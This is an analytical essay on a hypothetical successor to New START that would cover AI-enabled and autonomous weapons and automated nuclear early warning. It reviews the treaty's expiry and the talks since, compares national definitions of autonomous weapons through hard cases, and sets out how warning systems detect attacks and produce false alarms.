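# A successor to New START covering AI-enabled weapons and automated early warning

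## What New START did, how it ended and where talks stand

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) was the last agreement limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It took effect in 2011, expired on 5 February 2026 and has not been replaced. The two countries hold about 85% of the world's nuclear warheads, and for the first time in decades no treaty caps either arsenal.

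The successor treaty considered here is hypothetical. It would set new limits on those arsenals. It would also cover AI-enabled weapons and the automated systems that warn leaders of a nuclear attack, neither of which New START covered.

Strategic weapons are long-range nuclear missiles and bombers able to reach the other side's homeland. New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, which officials call tactical, theater or nonstrategic. Early warning means the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system that connects warning, decision and launch, from the sensors through the president to the crews in the silos and submarines. National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check another state's compliance from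 outside that state's territory.

Ratification is the step after signature by which a state formally accepts that a treaty binds it. To ratify a treaty, a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which in practice means votes from both parties. A joint statement or informal understanding needs no Senate vote, but the next president can easily drop it.

### The three limits

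New START set three central limits for each country, as laid out in NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers, deployed and non-deployed together (silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and the bombers themselves)

"Deployed" means, roughly, loaded and ready for use. A missile in its silo with three warheads counted as one towards the 700 limit and three towards the 1,550 limit. An empty silo or submarine tube counted only towards the 800 limit. That limit was meant to hinder breakout, a rapid return to prohibited capability after a period of compliance. A country with many empty silos could break out easily by loading missiles into them.

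The treaty backed its numerical limits with on-site inspections, regular data exchanges and a joint commission. It did not limit warheads in storage or any Chinese weapons. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, describes coverage as a grid of six blocks, with strategic and theater weapons for each of the United States, Russia and China. RFE/RL's *New START* reports his complaint that the treaty covered only two of the six. His grid does not include software or warning systems.

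### From halted inspections to expiry

Verification under New START ended long before its caps did. In 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections and meetings of the joint commission because of COVID-19. Washington tried to restart both in the second half of 2022, but Moscow refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He argued that Russia could not let American inspectors into its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). He did not withdraw from the treaty, and the Kremlin promised to stay within the caps. But Russia stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own and shutting out Russian inspectors.

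For New START's last three years, each side monitored the other's compliance from a distance. According to NTI's account of the State Department's annual reports, American officials detected no Russian breakout from the central limits. They also wrote, three years running, that they could not confirm that Russia was under the warhead limit, because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. This problem is much worse when a treaty requires checking a computer program.

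The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which Putin and President Joe Biden used in early 2021. Because no further extension was available, Putin informally proposed on 22 September 2025 that both countries keep to the central limits for a year after expiry, to allow time to negotiate a successor. President Donald Trump told a reporter on 5 October that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The White House never sent a formal reply. In January Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." On 4 February the Russian foreign ministry complained that Washington had deliberately left Russia's ideas unanswered. The treaty lapsed the next day.

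Hours later Trump posted that New START had been a bad deal and that American nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). In Geneva on 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, named two priorities: bringing in all Russian nuclear weapons and dealing with the growth of China's stockpile (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Neither priority concerned AI, and the officials who filled in the details did not use "modernized" to refer to new technology. China's ambassador replied the same day that Beijing would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

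### The reported six-month understanding

Washington and Moscow did not agree to keep the limits for another six months, at least not in any form that either president endorsed, though many people believed after that week that they had quietly done so.

The belief comes from an Axios scoop, *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026), whose headline was stronger than its story. Three sources told Axios that the two sides were "closing in" on a deal, but two of them cautioned that the draft still needed approval from both presidents. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had worked on it in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine, without active participation by the State Department's arms control officials. One source said the deal would last at least six months. A US official said it would have to be a handshake deal because the law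 did not permit another extension.

Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then said she was not aware of any such deal. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an "understanding", but only that both sides would act responsibly and that both saw the need to start talks soon. When reporters asked him about the six months, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", Isachenkov and Keaten reported. On 17 February, an audience member at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Yeaw about the deal. "There is no such agreement," he said. The most likely explanation is that the envoys discussed a real draft, but it was dropped before it reached the two presidents.

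Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the central limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He added, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, that Moscow would work actively on a new agreement if American interest in cooperation proved real. Washington made no matching promise. Yeaw held that the limits no longer bound the United States and that future force levels were up to the president and the Pentagon.

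It is hard to establish whether both countries are still under the old caps. DeCamp wrote in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) that neither side had shown any sign of adding warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. He cited no evidence, and without inspections or data exchanges, an absence of signs is weak evidence about warhead numbers. The quickest way to exceed the old limit would be to "upload" stored warheads onto missiles already in service. Rose Gottemoeller, the lead US negotiator of New START, warned senators in February that if Washington began uploading warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead.

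The Abu Dhabi meetings did leave one solid result. The two militaries agreed to reopen a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021.

### Talks since expiry

Both sides considered talks urgent in February, but the talks did not follow. Six months later, in August, the Russian daily Kommersant published *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), or "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good". According to its summary, Moscow had offered to prolong the limits, and Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under present conditions.

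In late September Trump raised three-way arms control in a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Песков* (2026) reports that Peskov was responding to this on 28 September when he said that talks between Russia and the United States should have resumed "yesterday". He added that the talks would take very long and painstaking work by experts and that, as far as Moscow knew, China still had no intention of joining. A Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026), also carries these remarks. Peskov's complaint about lost time is reasonable, but it fits poorly with Moscow's statement three weeks later. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that Russia saw no basis for resuming its dialogue with Washington on strategic stability.

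Officials from the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) met in New York in the week of 5 October as part of the P5 process, an informal arrangement dating from 2010. None of the five governments has publicly said what they discussed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had also been talking quietly about China's growing arsenal and a US accusation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Neither set of talks was a negotiation over limits.

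On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on the margins of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It was the first meeting of its kind, and they issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". The text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four numbered points. Three deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials before international courts. In the nuclear point, which is two sentences long, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

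The declaration contains no limits, freeze or timetable, and it does not mention New START, AI or early warning. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded at a news conference afterwards that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

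Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the nuclear point "useful but woefully insufficient". His comparison with earlier diplomacy, in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), is hard to rebut. The five nuclear powers endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, and went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. They also already had a dialogue, the P5 process, which has produced nothing tangible on arms control in sixteen years.

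One hopeful detail is that Xi's statement for the summit left out China's long-standing condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it engages in arms control with them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission may be a signal or may only reflect the statement's brevity. Ryabkov was discouraging the next day. He said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but he saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, whether with the United States alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov sounded a little warmer on 25 November, when he said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026), which took his comments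 from another Russian outlet.

As of December 2026, nobody is negotiating a successor to New START that covers AI. The United States is not negotiating nuclear limits of any sort with Russia or China, and AI would add another subject to the talks. Negotiations would be slow even if the politics changed. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, notes that New START took almost a year to negotiate even though both sides wanted it and had an older treaty, START I, to work from. They failed to agree on a successor in the fifteen years that followed. Albertson, the deputy director of a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would start much smaller, with advance notice of missile launches, a pledge not to interfere with national technical means, and a twice-yearly data exchange. He suggested settling these at a strategic stability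 dialogue, a format that Washington broke off after Russia invaded Ukraine and that Ryabkov sees no basis for reviving.

Much of the case for adding AI to this stalled agenda concerns decision time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less, so a president might have only minutes to decide after the first alarm. Software that analyzes sensor data faster could add to that time, but it could also produce a high-confidence false alarm that nobody has time to question. Machine learning might also help one country find the other's mobile missiles or submarines, giving the other a reason to build more of them or plan to launch sooner. A cap on warheads would not remove the incentive to launch sooner. New START also counted objects, and a software update can change what a weapon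 does without changing any count. NTI cites "destabilizing emerging technologies", along with China's growth, as a reason why a new arms race would be more complex than the Cold War one, and Ryabkov said after Shenzhen that it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms are appearing. Neither named AI, nor does Albertson in a list of military irritants that runs from missile defense to cyberspace. He asks what security problem a wider treaty would solve and what the United States would give in return, which its advocates ought to answer. For AI, any answer depends on which weapons the treaty would cover.

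## Which weapons would count as autonomous or AI-enabled

A treaty would have to distinguish three properties of a weapon that public debate often conflates. An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning (software that engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule) for some function, such as navigation or target recognition. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon has strategic effect if it can seriously threaten the other side's homeland or nuclear forces.

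A weapon can be autonomous, AI-enabled or strategic without being the other two. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, is autonomous because it picks its own targets by radar, but it needs no machine learning. A cruise missile that uses a trained image-recognition model to find the building its crew chose is AI-enabled but not autonomous. An intercontinental missile from the 1970s is strategic but neither autonomous nor AI-enabled.

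### Four definitions a drafter could borrow

The United States has the most detailed definition, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets by itself, decide when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

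The directive excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not ban any weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

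The directive's wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may add instructions too. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that also calls for an update, and the Senate's draft is more detailed.

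A second candidate definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which has worked on the subject in Geneva for years. The group operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its running draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology which, with no person intervening, is able to "identify, select, and engage" a target.

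That December version added the word "identify" to the chair's earlier text, which had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the verb as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, states were moving towards including it by March 2026 and arguing about how.

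The verb "identify" matters because a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition. If an officer loads a library of radar signatures into a drone and launches it, a government that wanted to keep the drone outside the definition could argue that people had already identified the target by type and that the machine only found an example. The Pentagon's text leaves less room for this argument because it defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

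UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a further draft from June 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told the committee preparing the convention's next review conference, according to a UN transcript. But Turkey stated for the record, according to another UN transcript, that the report's references to human control set no new legal standard and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty. The December draft opened with a bracketed phrase confining it to the convention's scope. A drafter who borrowed the definition for nuclear-armed weapons would have to remove that phrase.

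China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, Beijing listed five characteristics:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets
- an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect

In 2022 China used the same five criteria to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which stay under human control. A weapon must meet all five to count as unacceptable, and hardly any commander would want one that did. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

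In its papers for the group, Russia describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed technical means, other than ordnance, that carries out combat and support missions without an operator's involvement. "Ordnance" means munitions, so this definition excludes missiles, torpedoes and probably drones that destroy themselves on impact. Russia has also argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that a definition should not cover today's automated systems.

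The American and Geneva texts are the better starting points because the Chinese and Russian ones exclude nearly everything armies now field. A shared vocabulary would therefore be a concession by Beijing and Moscow, and they would expect something from Washington in return.

### Why function outlasts technology

The Pentagon first issued its directive in November 2012, weeks after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. The methods computers use to recognize objects have changed almost completely since then. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon survived the 2023 revision, as Human Rights Watch noted, because it describes what a weapon does, not how its software works.

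Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect enemy radar emitters and dive into them since the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, concludes that Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition decades before the current wave of AI. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by their use of neural networks would exclude Harpy but cover a bomber whose only AI predicts when the engines need servicing. Engineers could also avoid a technical definition by switching to a method the drafters had not thought of.

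Because of its learning criterion, China's list would exclude any drone that learns nothing in the field, however freely it chose its targets. Engineers can train a targeting model in a laboratory, freeze it and install it in thousands of such drones.

Functional definitions also go out of date, though more slowly, because they assume that a weapon's function can be judged from the weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If planning software picks the targets and passes coordinates to ordinary missiles, each missile only flies to the coordinates it receives. Just Security raises a similar problem with "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and execute multi-step operations. The Geneva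 phrase about a functionally integrated combination of components covers these cases better than the American "weapon system", because it could include software in a command post far from the missile.

The category "AI-enabled weapon" is unavoidably defined by technology. Nearly every new weapon may soon belong to it, so a numerical limit on them would make little sense. The term is more useful for deciding what the parties should disclose to each other.

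### Hard cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to six cases. Several entries are debatable, and governments might classify their own weapons differently.

| Case | US directive | Geneva draft, December 2025 | China's list | Russia's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship or base air defense in automatic mode | Autonomous, usually exempt from senior review | Probably autonomous | No, crews can stop it | No, an operator supervises |
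| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | No, it attacks only radars | No, it is ordnance |
| Unarmed vessel that tracks submarines | Outside the directive | No, it has no weapon | No, it is not lethal | Arguable, as a "support mission" |
| Poseidon, sent to a fixed coastal target | No, a person chose the target | No | No | No, if it is ordnance |
| Poseidon, hunting ships | Probably autonomous | Probably, if the text covers nuclear arms | No | No, if it is ordnance |
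| Ukraine's drones, June 2025 | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No |

Phalanx and the automatic modes of larger air defense systems, such as Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, exist because a person may react too slowly. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves can leave a crew well under a minute to respond. The Pentagon counts these modes as autonomous but waives senior review when an operator supervises the weapon and it defends a crewed ship or base by targeting objects, not people. A successor treaty would need a similar exemption, since no major navy would give up such defenses. The exemption would have to be limited to local defense, because extending it to interceptors that protect a whole country from nuclear missiles would draw the treaty into the dispute over US missile defense plans.

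**Loitering munitions** are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. Just Security's examples show how hard it is for outsiders to tell what such a drone did. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2, with no data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this, saying that a person carries out each precision strike. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as able to find, choose and attack targets with no operator, but Ukraine is not a neutral source because the drone was used against it.

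Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. The Pentagon's definitions allow this because an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A test based on intent works in a domestic policy because the Pentagon knows its own intentions. Moscow would have no reason to accept that test, so a treaty would have to classify weapons by what they can do.

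Just Security also describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one. Mobile nuclear missile launchers also scatter from their garrisons in a crisis, so a treaty would have to settle this question.

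**Vessels that track submarines.** In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Sea Hunter, a 40-meter uncrewed ship designed to follow quiet diesel submarines for months. It carried no weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. But a fleet of such ships that could follow every nuclear missile submarine at sea would upset the nuclear balance more than thousands of armed quadcopters would, because submarines are the part of an arsenal most likely to survive a first strike.

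No navy has publicly shown that it can do this, but the prospect already affects plans. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous systems threaten America's missile submarines, and therefore argued for a new mobile land-based missile. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the paper in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

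Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. Putin unveiled it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Radio waves penetrate seawater poorly, so Poseidon would have to steer itself for days with little or no contact, and writers often call it an autonomous weapon for that reason. But if a crew orders it to navigate to a particular harbor, people have chosen the target, as they do for a ballistic missile, which also can't be redirected after launch.

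Putin has also described aircraft carrier groups as possible targets. To hit moving ships after a long voyage, Poseidon would have to search for and identify them, which would probably make it autonomous under the American definition. Russia has published almost nothing about Poseidon's software, so outsiders cannot tell whether it can do this or whether it uses any machine learning.

Whether Poseidon counts as autonomous hardly matters for a successor treaty. New START's limits did not apply to Poseidon because they covered only missiles and bombers. Negotiators who want to include it should count it as a long-range nuclear weapon, because that is far easier to establish than what its computer does.

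On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small quadcopters, by Ukraine's count, from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which New START counted, and shorter-range Tu-22M3s, which it did not.

AI had a supporting role in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone had software that could correct its path after it lost the radio signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Ukraine's security service similarly said after the raid that pilots flew the drones, and that some drones that lost their signal continued under AI along preplanned routes. The number that did so is not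 public, and a drone that carried the software did not necessarily use it.

The attack therefore fits the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. Even a drone that lost contact and chose between two bombers in the same row would arguably have been attacking a specific group that a person had selected. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to this attack, the most damaging yet on a nuclear power's long-range bombers.

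### What should make a weapon "strategic"

Arms control treaties have treated conventional weapons as a secondary matter, but these weapons can threaten nuclear forces directly. A country that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack may build more of them. Su and colleagues explain that it may also be tempted to strike first or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. They cite Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers.

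Autonomy increases the threat most for targets that move or hide. A drone swarm that can search a forest without a radio link could look for mobile launchers where jamming would defeat remotely piloted drones. Autonomy adds much less to the threat against silos, airfields and warning radars, because their positions are already known. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that watches for incoming nuclear missiles, and Ukraine did not need AI to find it. Such an attack can still be extremely dangerous, because a state that loses part of its early warning may suspect that a nuclear strike will follow. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks on facilities vital to its nuclear response among the grounds for using nuclear weapons.

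India's strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base in May 2025 requires similar care. The base is in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and gives India's strike as a case that has already happened. Kimball probably overstates what the weapon did. India used BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, and Su and colleagues rely on a Pakistani think tank for the claim that these had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Even if that is right, the missiles flew to a fixed base, which India's commanders had presumably chosen. The danger came from the missiles' speed and Pakistan's uncertainty about their warheads. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether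 an incoming missile was nuclear.

The traditional test of range fits these cases poorly. The quadcopters that hit Russia's bombers could fly only a short distance, but trucks had already carried them across the country. A test based on payload would also miss these weapons, since both the quadcopters and the BrahMos missiles carried ordinary explosives. A test based on the target would capture all of these attacks, but it would also make almost any weapon strategic once someone aimed it at a silo. Inspectors could not use that test to count weapons, because they could not tell which quadcopters in a warehouse were strategic by looking at them.

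It makes sense to use the tests for different obligations. The parties can use range and nuclear payload to decide which weapons fall under a numerical limit, because states can declare such weapons in advance. They can use the target to define which attacks they promise not to make. Such a promise is hard to enforce in wartime, and it would not have bound Ukraine, which would not be a party.

### A draft definition and what it gets wrong

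A successor treaty could combine the American test with the broader Geneva idea of a system:

1. An autonomous weapon is one or more weapons, together with the sensors and software that direct them, that in any installed mode can select and attack a target after activation without further human action.
2. A person selects a target by choosing an individual object, a fixed location or a particular group of objects that the person has located. Choosing a type of object is not enough. The selection lapses if the weapon loses the target and has to search for it again.
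3. An AI-enabled weapon is one in which a model trained on data performs navigation, target recognition or target selection, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.
4. Strategic weapons include any nuclear-armed vehicle with a range above 5,500 kilometers, whether or not it is autonomous.
5. The parties will not use autonomous weapons, of any range or payload, to attack each other's strategic weapons or NC3.
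6. Limits on autonomous weapons do not apply to supervised systems that defend a ship, vehicle or base against incoming missiles, aircraft or drones.

The fourth clause takes its threshold from New START's definition of an intercontinental missile, and it would cover Poseidon without any need to argue about autonomy. The rule on lapsed selections settles the case of the scattered tanks, but it would also classify some existing anti-ship missiles as autonomous, and navies would object. Many of these missiles fly to an area and only then switch on a seeker to find the ship. The Pentagon treats them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

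The draft also does not cover some important weapons. Drones like those used in June 2025 fall outside the fifth clause as long as pilots choose which aircraft to attack. Negotiators could extend the clause to every conventional weapon, but each side would then have to give up attacks that its war plans may well include. A nuclear-armed drone with a range of 2,000 kilometers would not count toward the numerical limit even if it chose its own targets. Planning software that proposes a hundred targets for an officer to approve in a minute would count as human selection unless the treaty defined what a real human decision requires.

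The phrase "in any installed mode" closes the gap left by "intended", but a software update could install a new mode overnight. Submarine trackers would still not count because they carry no weapons. A separate rule against following missile submarines would be easy to write, but a government that complained of a violation would have to reveal where its submarine had been.

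## Which parts of early warning are automated and how they fail

The fifth clause of that draft would protect NC3 from autonomous weapons. It would not help when a warning system falsely reports an attack, as happened in both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

"Automated early warning" can mean a satellite that flags a hot spot, a program that predicts where a warhead will land, or a machine that decides whether the country is under attack. Much of this automation is old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) dates the use of automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades. A treaty that banned automated warning outright would ban every major warning system in service, so drafters need to know which steps machines already perform.

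### From launch to decision

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command, timed each step of the American response to a Russian missile attack. In his account, NORAD and STRATCOM do most of the early work. NORAD is the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, and STRATCOM runs American nuclear forces. The table combines Blair's timings with the account of warning software in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

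| Minutes after launch | Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared detection | Satellites detect the exhaust and transmit the data | Monitor |
| 1–4 | First assessment | Software filters the data and flags likely launches | Crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–10 | Conference | Displays combine the incoming reports | Officers reach the president and advisers, and STRATCOM's commander briefs them |
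| 10–15 | Radar confirmation | Radars track the missiles, and computers predict impact areas | Crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | Decision | Software presents options and consequences | The president decides |
| 17–27 | Order and launch | Software composes the launch message | Officers and crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | First warheads land | | |

The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, but other things are hot or bright too. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom of information law. The manual divides warning into detection, which separates a launch from background such as the aurora or solar glare; discrimination, which determines whether the launch threatens US interests; and notification, which alerts the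 command centers. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but according to the manual, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes notes that newer procedures may have replaced the manual, but a sensor set to miss fewer real launches will still generally report more false ones.

Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then search for the missiles themselves. A radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight that causes a false detection by an infrared satellite does not affect it. American officers call this use of two physical principles "dual phenomenology". Waiting for radar confirmation adds delay, because a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

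According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, however, officers contact the president based on satellite data alone, and STRATCOM's commander starts the briefing before the radars have detected anything. Both accounts may be right if "alert" means a confirmed attack, but then the president would already be considering a response when the confirmation arrived.

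Blair estimated that the president would have up to seven minutes to hear updates and decide. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves two or three minutes at best. Neither figure is official, and both assume that the president wants to fire land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them.

Russian leaders probably have less time than American leaders. The physicist Theodore Postol estimated, in slides published by the Los Alamos Study Group (2022), that Russian radars would give seven to eight minutes' warning of missiles from American submarines. Seven to eight minutes into Blair's American timeline, officers would still be assembling the conference.

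### What machines do now and what governments plan

In the United States, software compares sensor data with preset thresholds and generates alerts automatically. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the feeds and characterizes the threat. Other programs calculate each missile's path, impact point and time to target, and check whether an alert is likely to be genuine. Saltini and colleagues stress that none of these programs decides to launch.

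Whether automated early warning counts as AI depends on the definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes the programs that fuse warning data as "classic AI", meaning rules that people wrote, and adds that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning. Three months later, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control, and communications. The two statements are compatible only if he did not count hand-written rules as AI. A treaty that used the term "AI" without defining it would invite the same disagreement.

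Saltini and colleagues go further and infer that the integration of cutting-edge AI is probably under way. They point to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let nuclear weapons laboratories test their models. This is weak evidence about early warning, because those laboratories design warheads and do not operate the warning network. STRATCOM told Congress in a 2025 statement that AI was central to modernizing NC3, which is better evidence of intent but does not show deployment. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, STRATCOM's current commander, Richard Correll, said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technologies. Participants in the scientists' workshop thought much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI.

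The hardware plans are better documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list a new generation of infrared satellites. The first launch had slipped to 2026, and two of the satellites are due to watch the polar region from 2028. According to The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack*, a ground system called FORGE is meant to gather and network the data. If machine learning enters American early warning, FORGE would be a natural place for it, though this is a guess.

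The Soviet Union fielded a partly automated satellite system, Oko, in the early 1980s, and Russia has been replacing it with satellites called Tundra. Postol argues from their orbits that they still watch the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile stands out against black space, and cannot look straight down at launches worldwide. The orbits alone do not prove this, because the United States also has infrared sensors in highly elliptical orbits, and those look down. Russia has published almost nothing about the software that processes the data, so any claim that Russia uses machine learning for warning is speculation.

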